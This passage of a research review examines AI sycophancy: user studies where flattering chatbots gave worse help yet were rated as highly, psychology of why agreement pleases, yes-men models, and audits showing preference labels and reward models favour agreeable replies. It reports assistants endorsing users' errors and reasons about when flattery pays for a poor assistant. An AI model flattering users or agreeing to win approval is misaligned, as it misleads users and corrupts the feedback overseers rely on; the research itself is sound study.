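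The 58% figure is probably too high as a measure of how much people relied on the sycophantic version. When the assistant agreed with a participant's first answer, the final answer was the same whether the participant followed the assistant or ignored it, so merely typing in the question counted as trusting the model. Participants' comments support this interpretation. Among those who never saw the correct answers, 16 followed the sycophantic version throughout, yet 15 of them said its responses were neither reliable nor accurate. Most gave its constant agreement as the reason.

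Carro showed the correct answers to half of each group after every question, and this is one of the few studies to vary whether users find out about errors. Among users of the sycophantic version, reported trust fell significantly only in the half who saw the answers (p = 0.0016, against p = 0.26 for the rest). Carro concludes that people distrust flattery whether or not they can verify the output. The comments support that conclusion, but the questionnaire results suggest that finding out matters. Each half had only about 25 people, and Carro reports no test of the difference between them, so the question remains open. Seeing the answers did not change behaviour much. By subtraction, 13 of the people who saw them followed the model throughout, against 16 of those who did not.

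The experiment has other problems. Carro excluded 70 of the original 170 participants, some because they didn't follow the instructions and others because the custom model malfunctioned and gave accurate answers. Carro describes the flattery as highly exaggerated. Many participants recognised that the tool was odd, and 38% said they would keep using language models under different conditions, such as with standard ChatGPT, so their distrust was of this particular assistant. Since an assistant that always agrees is wrong whenever the user is wrong, participants may have been reacting to bad answers as much as to flattery.

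A shopping experiment in *RLHS* (2025) also had participants decide whether to buy a product with an assistant's help, then rate their satisfaction before and after learning the outcome. At first, a model trained on people's immediate reactions scored 3.74, slightly higher than a model trained with hindsight. After participants learned the outcome, the model trained with hindsight scored significantly higher than the other, at 3.71. The experiment compared training methods and did not vary flattery directly, but it shows that which of two assistants is rated higher can change once people learn the outcome.

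### Bad help that people liked just as well

An assistant's errors can come to light without lowering users' opinion of it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who were new to machine learning to fix two small prediction programs. Each program had four planted faults, such as badly unbalanced data. Students used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a corrective chatbot for the other, with 10 to 15 minutes for each.

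Both chatbots used GPT-4.1. A separate model, given the solutions, first identified the student's misconceptions and passed them to the chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot was instructed to support the student's idea anyway. The corrective one had no extra instructions and tended to point out the mistake. Bo and colleagues varied only agreement and tried to keep praise and tone the same. The corrective chatbot was therefore not especially cold, and its sample reply in the paper opens with "Great idea" before turning to the misconceptions.

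The researchers scored the repaired programs on data the students had not seen, with 0% for no improvement and 100% for a full repair. The average was 49.3% with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one, a score statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Students brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots equally often and relied on both to a similar degree, but they spent about 47% of their working process following unhelpful advice from the sycophantic chatbot, compared with about 3% for the corrective one. One student received code for an irrelevant fix, took it as a sign of being on the right track, and spent several exchanges trying to make it run.

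A quiz before and after each task measured the students' beliefs. Students became more confident in correct statements with the corrective chatbot, but the sycophantic one did not improve their calibration in this way. The number of correct answers did not differ significantly. The harm was smaller among students who already used chatbots heavily.

Students nonetheless gave the two chatbots similar scores for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. In interviews, 17 of the 24 (71%) described no difference related to agreement, and 12 of those 17 had noticed no difference at all. Agreement gave the sycophantic chatbot no visible advantage, though a study this small could have missed a moderate difference in the ratings.

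The students could see their performance scores as they worked. Although they reported less improvement after using the sycophantic chatbot, they didn't blame it. One thought he had done worse because his questions were uninformed, and another believed the chatbot had offered no alternatives because he had not asked open questions. Half the students described everyday chatbots that contradicted themselves to agree with the user, yet most of them didn't notice the problem in this experiment.

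Correction also had a small drawback. One student insisted that his program was not overfitting (learning its training data too closely). The corrective chatbot told him it was, but he ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because he still thought it was wrong.

The performance gap may be larger than it would be in ordinary use, since few assistants are backed by a model that already has the answers. But a gap this large makes the flat satisfaction ratings more striking. A company that looked only at satisfaction in this experiment would have had little reason to prefer the more effective chatbot.

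### What users notice, and who wants it

People have more time to notice flattery outside the laboratory. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT between July and December 2025. They read part of this material closely to find recurring themes and used word lists to estimate how common each theme was.

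Many users spotted flattery by its stock phrases, such as calling an ordinary question brilliant. Others tested for it. One person building a start-up gave ChatGPT deliberately bad business ideas, and it supported them all. Users also put the same question to a rival assistant, or asked it twice with different slants to see whether the answer changed to match. Most of these checks require some knowledge of the subject or a second source, which Bo's students lacked.

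Some users who noticed the flattery learned to skip the compliments, while others moved to different assistants or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions for making ChatGPT more critical. One user, who had relied on ChatGPT's encouragement to build a project, lost all motivation after realising that the encouragement meant little.

Noshin and colleagues found that other users wanted the affirmation, especially people dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. Some said validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis, and a few said it had saved their lives. One commenter compared it to "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client without judgment. Some of this validation may have been warranted, such as telling someone that it took courage to seek help.

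The word-list estimate put positive feeling at 9.96% of the discussion and negative feeling at 9.46%. This is weak evidence of an even split, because counting emotional words can't reliably separate praise for flattery from praise for something else, and people who post on a ChatGPT forum are not typical users. The posts do show that people who notice flattery don't always reject it, which fits the small effect of the warning labels.

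### Checkable facts and personal conduct

Researchers have varied visibility and the discovery of errors within individual studies. The evidence for two other possible explanations comes from comparing studies, which also differ in their models, tasks and participants.

One possible explanation is that flattery fails when users can check the answer. Carro's trivia questions and Bo's programming tasks had right answers, while the quarrels in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues did not. But none of these studies tested the same assistant on both kinds of question, and Carro's participants lost trust while Bo's students did not. Carro's participants could often see that the model was echoing them, whereas Bo's students received plausible technical advice and blamed themselves when it failed. A flattering assistant seems to lose trust on checkable questions only if users check the answer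 and attribute the error to the assistant.

The other explanation is that people welcome flattery about their own conduct but resent it about outside facts. This fits Cheng's results on quarrels and Carro's on trivia. But Naveed and Fain studied public policy, which is also an outside subject, and found that the flattering personas did as well as the default one while the objective persona lost approval. Sun and Wang's neutral chatbot also seemed more authentic when it agreed with users about driverless cars.

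*The Social Sycophancy Scale* comes closest to directly testing whether people trust flattery less on some subjects than on others. It compared flattering and less flattering chatbots in moral and personal conversations. The gap between the chatbots in perceived uncritical agreement was larger in the moral conversations (1.97 points) than in the personal ones (1.53), but the gap in overall perceived sycophancy did not differ significantly. These ratings measure how easily people notice flattery, but testing whether their trust in it depends on the subject would require an experiment that changes only the subject.

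What a claim is about and whether it can be checked are also hard to separate in practice. The baking entrepreneur's $19 margin is a claim about an outside fact, and a courier bill will eventually show that it is wrong. If the assistant praises her courage in leaving her job, no similar evidence will disprove the praise.

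## Why agreement is pleasant and looks like accuracy

When an assistant confirms the baking entrepreneur's $19 margin, she may rate the answer highly because it feels good, which would mean she wants comfort, at least partly. She may also want accuracy and think the assistant is competent because it reached the figure she had worked out herself, which is the only evidence she has. Either reason could lead her to press the thumbs-up, but different things would make her stop.

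Psychologists have studied several motives behind the first explanation. The table sets three of them beside the second, which is about inference.

| Explanation | Why the agreeing reply scores higher | When its lead should shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem | Criticism threatens her view of herself | The topic has little to do with her, or she already feels secure |
| Dissonance | Criticism clashes with a decision she has committed herself to | She has not committed herself yet, or she needs the objections for a task |
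| Feeling understood | A reply that takes her side seems to grasp her situation | A critic shows an equally good grasp of it |
| Inference | A reply that matches her belief is more likely to come from a good assistant | She checks the answer, or learns that the assistant agrees with everyone |

Advisers may also echo a person's opinion because that person has nothing else to judge them by. They may hold back criticism because they overestimate how badly it will go.

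### Defending a view

The psychologist Leon Festinger argued in 1957 that people who have committed themselves to a decision feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when they meet evidence against it. He predicted that they would relieve the discomfort by seeking out support for the decision. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled 91 studies of whether people choose information that supports their views, with just under 8,000 participants. In a typical study, people stated a view or made a decision, such as whether to extend a shop manager's contract, and then chose articles to read from a list in which half supported their position and half contradicted it.

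On average, people preferred the supporting articles (d = 0.36, 95% CI 0.34 to 0.39). *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* converts this into 1.92 supporting articles for every opposing one, so about a third of the choices were for opposing articles.

The preference was stronger on issues tied to people's values, such as abortion (d = 0.51), than on other issues (d = 0.24). It was weaker among people who had just received support for their view (d = 0.16) than among those who had received neither support nor challenge (d = 0.38). People preferred opposing articles when those were more useful for a task, such as preparing for a debate (d = −0.39), although this result comes from only 11 of the 300 groups.

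When an issue could affect their own future, people avoided opposing articles at least as much as before. The baking entrepreneur might therefore avoid criticism even with her savings at risk, until a bank asks her to defend her figures.

Factors linked to defending a view explained 13% of the variation in results, and factors linked to accuracy explained a further 7%. This comparison favours defence, because Hart and colleagues entered seven defence factors first and only two accuracy factors afterwards. The studies are also old, with a median publication year of 1981, and most participants were students. A bigger limitation is that the studies measured what people chose to read. Hart and colleagues excluded research on how much people liked material they had already read, which would be closer to rating an assistant's reply.

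### Protecting self-image

Criticism of someone's work may hurt more than an article about an outside issue. In *Shopping for Confirmation* (2016), Green, Gino and Staats studied how people respond to colleagues who criticise them. About 250 employees of a food processing company in the western United States rated themselves and their peers each December from 2012 to 2014, and listed the colleagues in their network each January. Employees were more likely to drop a colleague who rated them lower than they rated themselves. If their job required them to keep working with that person, they looked for new contacts outside their usual circle.

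Employees who looked for new contacts in this way performed worse over the next year. The field data alone cannot show that losing the critic caused the decline, since an employee whose work is already getting worse may also receive more criticism.

Green and colleagues then ran an experiment with 305 students. Each wrote a short story and rated its creativity out of ten. A partner's review then rated it two points above or below the writer's own rating. For a later team quiz, 70.1% of students who got the higher review wanted the same partner, compared with 56.2% of those who got the lower one. Students found the lower review more threatening, and this sense of threat statistically accounted for the whole difference.

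Green and colleagues report the same pattern in a second experiment, where the favourable review only agreed with the writer's own rating rather than exceeding it by two points. They also found that students who could first affirm their own worth did not find criticism threatening and kept the partner. Both results fit the self-esteem explanation.

This evidence may be unreliable. It comes from a research poster, and journals have retracted several other papers that Gino co-wrote because of problems with their data. Even if it is accurate, it shows that most students chose to work again with someone who had marked them down.

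People can also dislike someone who brings bad news for reasons unrelated to competence. National Affairs' *Questionable Decisions* summarises eleven experiments by Leslie John, Hayley Blunden and Heidi Liu, in which people found messengers unlikeable even when they weren't responsible for the news. An assistant that points out the missing delivery costs could lose approval in the same way, even though it didn't make the mistake.

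People also want to feel understood, which is separate from wanting praise. In the choice study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who picked the flattering chatbot were more likely to say it had understood them best. One possible reason is that a supportive reply tends to repeat the user's own reasons, which looks like evidence of listening. A critic may have followed those reasons just as closely but show it less, because the whole reply is about a problem such as delivery costs.

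### Praise that people know is empty

If comfort explains the appeal of flattery, flattery should work to some extent even on people who don't believe it. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested this with 41 people. Each participant thought of an animal, and a computer tried to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. The computer also gave participants sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback.

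Participants in the flattery group knew that the computer's praise was unrelated to their performance. They still felt better and thought more highly of the computer than those who received generic feedback, and they reacted much like the people who believed the praise was sincere. The groups, with about 14 people each, were too small to estimate the size of the effect well, but the experiment suggests that people can enjoy a compliment from a machine even when they know it doesn't reflect how well they did.

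Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta studied a commercial version of this at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). In one of their studies, as HKUST describes it, 55 students received a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional department store. The researchers measured the students' instant and more considered reactions to the store, then asked again three days later about their attitudes and whether they intended to buy.

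When people thought about the leaflet's compliments, they discounted them because the store had an obvious motive. Their instant reaction remained more favourable and, according to the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, had more influence on what followed. The leaflet's writers knew nothing about the people reading it, so its praise gave readers no information about themselves. What readers inferred about the store's judgment therefore cannot easily explain why the leaflet worked.

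### Agreement as evidence of quality

A person who isn't seeking comfort could still prefer a source that agrees with her. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) starts with readers who want only the truth but cannot directly observe a newspaper's accuracy. Suppose a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion. A reader who thinks this very unlikely will sensibly suspect that the newspaper has poor information or poor judgment. Inaccurate sources contradict well-founded beliefs more often than accurate ones do, so a contradiction counts against the source.

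Some invented numbers show how this works for an assistant. A user is 80% sure of a claim. She thinks the assistant is equally likely to be good, which means right 90% of the time, or poor, which means right 60% of the time. A good assistant agrees with her when the claim is true and it answers correctly, or when the claim is false and it makes a mistake:

P(agrees if good) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

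P(agrees if poor) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

Because the two kinds of assistant are equally likely at the start, Bayes's rule reduces to comparing these numbers:

P(good if it agrees) = 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.56) ≈ 57%

P(good if it disagrees) = 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.44) ≈ 37%

Agreement raises her estimate of the probability that the assistant is good by 7 percentage points, while disagreement lowers it by 13. Disagreement has a larger effect because she didn't expect it. The drop also grows with her confidence in the claim. If she were 95% sure of the claim, disagreement would lower her estimate to about 25%. If she thought the claim was equally likely to be true or false, she would learn nothing about the assistant's quality from its answer.

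If she later checks and learns the truth, her estimate depends only on whether the assistant was right. The probability that it is good becomes 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, if it was right, and 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, if it was wrong. The probability therefore rises from 37% to 60% for an assistant that disagreed and was right, and falls from 57% to 20% for one that agreed and was wrong.

Suppose developers train an assistant to convince a user that it is a good assistant, and she takes its replies at face value. Before analysing her claim, the assistant has no reason to think it true or false, but its analysis then indicates that the claim is false. A poor assistant makes a better impression by agreeing with her unless she checks more than about 71% of the time. For a good assistant, whose analysis is more reliable, the threshold is about 38%. Occasional checking may therefore be enough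 to keep a good assistant honest but not a poor one.

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's own model, readers are warier because they know that some outlets slant their reports. The best outlets always know and report the truth, while ordinary ones receive imperfect information and choose what to print. If nobody checks the reports, an ordinary outlet must confirm the audience's belief exactly as often as the best outlets do to avoid revealing that it is ordinary.

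If an audience is 80% sure of a belief, a perfectly accurate news outlet would confirm it 80% of the time. An outlet whose information is right 90% of the time would confirm it only 74% of the time if it reported honestly. To reach 80%, it would have to misreport 6 of every 26 findings that contradict the audience, or about 23%. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that this slanting can leave everyone worse off, including the outlets. The slanting disappears once readers are likely enough to learn the truth.

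They therefore expect less bias in weather forecasts than in reports from a foreign war, whose outcome readers may not learn for years. As evidence, they note that local sports columnists do not excessively favour the home team when predicting results. Competition can help too, because a rival may expose a mistake. Similarly, a user who asks a second assistant may catch the first one flattering her, unless the second also leans towards her view.

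People rate studies as better when the results match their beliefs, which psychologists often take as a sign of bias. Gentzkow and Shapiro reply that a rational reader would do the same. But Kappes, Harvey and colleagues (2020), in *Confirmation bias in the utilization of others' opinion strength*, found that people adjusted their confidence appropriately to the strength of opinions that agreed with theirs, but failed to use the strength of opposing ones. This is harder to defend, because a rational user would take a firm objection more seriously than a hesitant one.

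The inference also reverses if the user suspects flattery. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to be a good one, which agrees 74% of the time, or a flatterer, which always agrees. Agreement then lowers the probability that the assistant is good from 50% to about 43%, while a single disagreement rules out the flatterer. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, describe a related incentive in the workplace, where a person may defy an instruction so that others believe his own information is good.

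### An adviser whom the boss judges by her own opinion

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, sources are more honest when people can check their reports, but sometimes nobody can. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains why an employee may then tell his boss what she already thinks, even if she would rather hear the truth.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* describes a model in which a boss needs to estimate a number, such as the best value for part of a design. An employee can study the problem, and working harder gives him a more accurate estimate. The boss wants to reward effort, but neither will learn the true number, so the best she can do is pay him more when his report is closer to her own, rougher estimate.

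This arrangement encourages effort. The employee and his boss are estimating the same number, so careful work will usually bring him closer to her estimate than guessing would. If he knows nothing about her view, his own estimate is also his best prediction of hers, and he has no reason to change it.

The trouble starts when he gets a hint of her opinion. Suppose she wants to know how many subscribers a new service will attract. His research suggests 400, but he has heard her mention 700. Since his pay depends on matching her figure, he reports a number closer to 700. She learns less from his research than she paid for, and his report seems to confirm her view.

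Nobody in this model enjoys flattery. The boss creates the problem by trying to reward good work when she can measure it only by her own judgment. She can make pay depend less on that judgment, which encourages honesty but gives workers less reason to work hard. Prendergast shows that some firms therefore do best without incentive pay, and that conformity can lead firms to centralise their decisions.

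Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that firms must choose between effort and honesty. They show that what they call an integrity contract can make the employee both work and report truthfully. Whether effort and honesty conflict therefore depends on how the boss uses her own opinion to set the employee's pay.

A user who rates an answer she cannot check is in much the same position as the boss in Prendergast's model, and she often reveals her opinion in the question. An assistant trained on such ratings can learn to use that hint. A thumbs-up or a preference label is a cruder reward than the contract Ewerhart and Schmitz propose. Prendergast's model can thus explain why an assistant learns to agree even when its raters sincerely want accuracy.

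### Expecting honesty to go badly

People may also avoid honest criticism because they overestimate the harm it will do. In *You Can Handle the Truth*, Levine and Cohen (2018) tested this outside the laboratory by asking some participants to be completely honest in every interaction for three days, and others to be kind or to pay attention to how they communicated. They compared the participants' experiences with the predictions of people who only imagined following the same instructions.

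In a laboratory experiment, participants honestly discussed personal and potentially difficult questions with someone close to them. In another experiment, they were asked to give that person negative feedback. UChicago News' *People can afford to be more honest than they think* reports that, across the experiments, honesty was more pleasant and brought people closer than they had expected.

The effect mainly concerns speakers, who expect honest conversations to go worse than they do. Listeners also reacted less badly than speakers feared. But a listener can take criticism better than the speaker expected and still prefer praise, so the experiments do not show that people would rate an honest critic above a flatterer. The speakers and listeners in the laboratory also knew each other well, whereas a chatbot user may have little reason to assume good intentions.

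In *Expressed and perceived honesty benefits relationships even when couples are not accurate*, Le, Chee and Shimshock (2025) linked both speaking honestly and seeing one's partner as honest with better relationships. The link held even when partners misjudged each other's honesty, so seeming honest may bring some benefit of its own. The research review *Honest Behavior* (2023), however, warns that honest negative feedback may have social drawbacks and that dishonesty can improve a person's reputation, at least in the short term.

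In AI, Levine and Cohen's result applies most directly to the people who write model answers or decide how an assistant should behave. They may overestimate how badly users will take correction and so make the assistant gentler than users need. The result does not explain why users rate flattering replies higher. In the PRISM survey, people asked in advance for truthfulness and hardly anyone asked for praise, so users may underestimate how much they will like agreement.

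### What the AI experiments can tell apart

When Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one on personal problems, the flattering version scored higher on emotional support but almost the same on practical advice. If agreement had mainly made the chatbot seem more accurate, its advice should have seemed more useful too. On personal problems, people probably prefer the flattering version more because it comforts them and makes them feel understood than because they take its agreement as a sign of accuracy.

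Users' inferences about accuracy may still matter when the alternative to agreement is open disagreement. In the worked example, disagreement hurts an assistant more than agreement helps it. When Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism, people also trusted the critic's competence less. Users may have concluded that a critic who contradicted them was probably wrong, or they may equally have resented the criticism and rated the critic lower on everything. Both explanations fit the ratings.

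The warning-label experiment separates the explanations better. The warning reduced trust in the chatbot's performance only slightly, although users who believe that a chatbot agrees with people even when they are wrong should stop treating its agreement as a sign of quality. Similarly, flattery kept some of its appeal in studies by Fogg and Nass and by Chan and Sengupta after people had reason to discount it. The comparison is loose because people may not have applied the warning to their own conversation.

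The evidence on checking is mixed. In Carro's small experiment, seeing the correct answers seemed to reduce trust in the flattering model somewhat, as the inference explanation predicts. But Bo's students did not think less of the sycophantic chatbot because of their poor results. In the worked example, checking works because the user knows who made the mistake.

This evidence does not distinguish very well between self-esteem and dissonance as explanations. A user who describes a quarrel may want to protect both her self-image and her earlier decision. Flattery also raised ratings somewhat more in the imagined disputes used by Cheng and colleagues than in conversations about people's own conflicts. This difference may not count against the self-esteem explanation, because the researchers asked participants in the imagined disputes to picture themselves as the person at fault. Those participants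 also read only a single reply, while people discussing their own conflicts had an eight-turn chat.

A sharper test would measure users' confidence before a chatbot contradicts them. Confident users should penalise disagreement most if the inference explanation is right, but less than unsure users if the defence explanation is right, because people who feel sure of a view have less need to protect it. Hart and colleagues found that confident people had a weaker preference for supporting articles (d = 0.23) than people with low confidence (d = 0.45), but this concerned what people chose to read, and it is an open question whether the same holds for ratings of an assistant.

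Researchers could also use a task that gives people no personal motive to prefer one answer. In an experiment by Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018), participants chose between biased information sources and earned money for correctly guessing whether a hidden state was "green" or "orange". The colour had no bearing on their pride or past conduct. If people in a similar experiment still preferred a chatbot that agreed with their first guess, their reasoning, whether faulty or sensible, would be a more likely cause than a wish for comfort.

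Prendergast's explanation concerns how an adviser responds to rewards, so user ratings alone cannot test it. Most of the AI experiments do not test it either, because they gave an already trained model written instructions to flatter or criticise. To test whether approval teaches an assistant to agree, researchers need to examine the labels used to train it and how training on them changes its behaviour.

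## What human preference labels reward

If the people who label training data prefer flattering responses, a reward model trained on their labels will probably score those responses higher. Researchers had suspected this since at least 2021, and a team at Anthropic then looked for it in real labels. Their paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), is usually cited for the claim that human feedback teaches assistants to flatter, but it concludes more cautiously that sycophancy is "likely driven in part" by human judgments.

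### What predicts a label

The labels came from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which paid workers chose the more helpful of two replies. Sharma and colleagues drew 15,000 pairs at random and had GPT-4 compare the replies on 23 features, such as which was friendlier, more concise, more truthful or a better match for the user's beliefs. A feature scored +1 if reply A was ahead, −1 if B was ahead and 0 if they tied. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

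P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₃f₂₃))

Each f is a feature's score and each w is its weight. If the replies have the same score on every feature, the probability is 50%. A positive weight on friendliness means that labellers tended to choose the friendlier reply when the other 22 features were equal.

No single feature moved the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, so a reply that was ahead on one feature alone would win at most about 56% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though in some versions of the analysis an authoritative manner predicted the labels better. Truthfulness also improved a reply's chances. Together the features correctly predicted 71.3% of the labels the researchers had held back. A large reward model trained on the same data correctly predicted about 72%, so the list of features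 probably leaves out little that a reward model could learn.

"Matching the user's beliefs" covers more than flattery, though. The researchers asked GPT-4 which reply agreed better with the user's stated or implied preferences, biases and beliefs, whether or not the user was right. Someone who asks for dinner ideas without meat has stated a preference, and a reply that suggests only meatless dishes matches it better. The result probably means partly that labellers liked replies that did what the user had asked. It can't simply mean that they liked correct answers, because truthfulness had its own weight.

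### A persuasive falsehood against a correction

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They sorted the misconceptions into eight difficulty levels by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The easiest level includes the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest includes the belief that all cells have a nucleus. For each misconception, they prepared a bare correction (such as "I don't think that's right"), a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive paragraph that agreed with the user.

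The reward model used to train Claude 2, itself trained partly on human labels, scored the agreeing paragraph above the bare correction 95% of the time. The bare correction was a single short sentence, so length and detail may account for much of the lead. The explained correction usually beat the agreeing paragraph. The agreeing paragraph came close only on the hardest misconceptions, where it won 45% of the time, or on about 15 of 33. Some of those 33 are arguable, such as the claim that processed and junk food have made human diets worse, and the researchers concede that a few statements in the set may be true.

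The comparison also favoured the false responses. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to deceive people as subtly as it could, generated 4,096 drafts for each misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the corrections. The 45% figure therefore shows how often flattery selected this carefully could beat a good correction on hard questions, and is a poor guide to how often flattery wins in ordinary training data.

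Five crowd-workers then compared the explained correction with the agreeing paragraph for each misconception, giving 1,330 judgments. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had to judge without looking anything up, and none of them was the user who held the belief. A worker may have preferred the agreeing paragraph about cells because they didn't know that bacteria lack a nucleus, rather than because they enjoyed being agreed with.

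### Validation and hedging in advice

Flattery can take less obvious forms than agreeing with false facts, and *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for three of them in preference data. GPT-4o judged whether each reply validated the user's feelings or perspective, avoided giving clear guidance (indirectness), or accepted the user's framing without question. The study compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,445 requests for advice from the LMSys, UltraFeedback and PRISM datasets, and in 10,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF.

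| Behaviour | Advice, preferred | Advice, rejected | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepting the framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness are statistically significant in both samples, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that preference training rewards social sycophancy. But the differences are small, at most six points. UltraFeedback's ratings come from an AI judge, so the advice figures don't reflect only human preferences.

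The last row of the table suggests that preference labels don't explain everything. When Cheng and colleagues tested finished assistants on requests for advice, the models left the user's framing unchallenged in 88% of cases, compared with 60% for human advisers. Yet the replies labellers preferred accepted the framing no more often than the ones they rejected. Labellers don't seem to have rewarded this behaviour, so it probably comes from something else.

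### Sorting warranted agreement from flattery

A label that favours validation may be reasonable if the user deserved to be validated. Neither the regression nor the *ELEPHANT* comparison measured whether the user did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta built their grader to distinguish deserved validation from undeserved validation.

After labelling the validity of each of the user's claims, the grader rates the reply's agreeability on a seven-step scale: strong challenge (0), soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutrality, omission, implicit validation and explicit validation (6). It then uses both judgments to flag inappropriate agreement, where the reply fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

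Suppose the baking entrepreneur writes that her husband has no right to know what she does with their joint savings, and the grader judges this moral claim invalid. If the assistant firmly tells her she is wrong, its reply scores 0. If it tells her she is right to keep it to herself, its reply scores 6 and the grader flags it. If she writes that four deliveries at $9 cost $36, answering "exactly right" also scores 6, but the grader does not flag it.

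Three of the researchers labelled 299 replies to check the grader, which matched their majority view on 275 (92%). Five experts then agreed on labels for 99 more cases, and the grader matched 92.9% of their yes-or-no judgments. Some of these labellers also designed the study, so the match mainly shows that the grader applies the team's definition consistently. Other people might label the same replies differently.

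Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets (HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment) and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. Chatbot Arena is an open platform where users compare replies from two models and vote. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries chose among four replies, and the researchers split these choices into pairs. The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

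| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie. Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The HH-RLHF figure is close to the 56% maximum for a single feature in Sharma and colleagues' regression, which used the same dataset but a quite different method. It should be somewhat higher than that maximum because Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not control for other qualities of the replies. A more agreeable reply may also be better written, and in Chatbot Arena, where the two replies usually come from different models,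 it may come from the better model.

The gaps in the first table include cases where the assistant agreed with a user who was right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also split the pairs by the kind of claim the user had made.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
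| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Labellers for HH-RLHF and Community Alignment seem to have cared whether the user's moral claim was defensible. Between the contested and invalid moral rows, the gap falls from 14.7 points to 3.4 in HH-RLHF and from slightly positive to slightly negative in Community Alignment. If these labellers simply liked to see users agreed with, the gap should be about as large in both rows. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was large in both rows and larger for invalid claims.

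The figure of 23.4 is the strongest evidence in these data that people reward flattery, but it may be imprecise. A category needed only a little over 100 comparisons to appear in the table. If this one was near that minimum and had the usual share of ties for Chatbot Arena, its margin of error would be about 13 points. The true gap would probably still be positive, but it might be no larger than the one for valid facts. By the same reasoning, the −2.3 in Community Alignment may not differ from zero.

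Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted how often the grader flagged inappropriate agreement. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, it flagged preferred replies only slightly more often than rejected ones, and in Community Alignment the rates were almost equal. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user deserved it. The researchers conclude that the labels weaken the simple account that people generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter.

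But a reward model may learn from even well-judged labels that agreement is good in general. If most users in a dataset are right, labellers will reasonably choose the replies that agree with them. The model could then give a high score to a reply that confirms the entrepreneur's $19 margin, although no labeller had rewarded a wrong "yes". Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking how valid users' claims are before training and giving more weight to cases that needed a correction. They did not test this remedy, because they audited labels without training a model on them.

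### Who gives the label

The three datasets differ in who chose the preferred replies and what their task was. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, while HH-RLHF workers are paid to act as users. Community Alignment was designed to study how values differ between people, so its annotators may have judged the replies with values in mind. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these roles lead people to express different preferences.

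The effect of high stakes supports this. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, and stayed close to zero in Community Alignment. People with a real problem may want reassurance most when the problem is serious, while paid workers may become more careful when a mistake could hurt someone. The datasets also differ in topics, models and annotators' countries, so the labelling task is only one possible cause.

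It matters who the labellers are because reward models learn their biases, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. If labellers choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 59% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that reply a reward about 0.36 points higher. At 52.5%, the difference is only 0.10 points. Further training can enlarge this difference but, in their analysis, does not create it.

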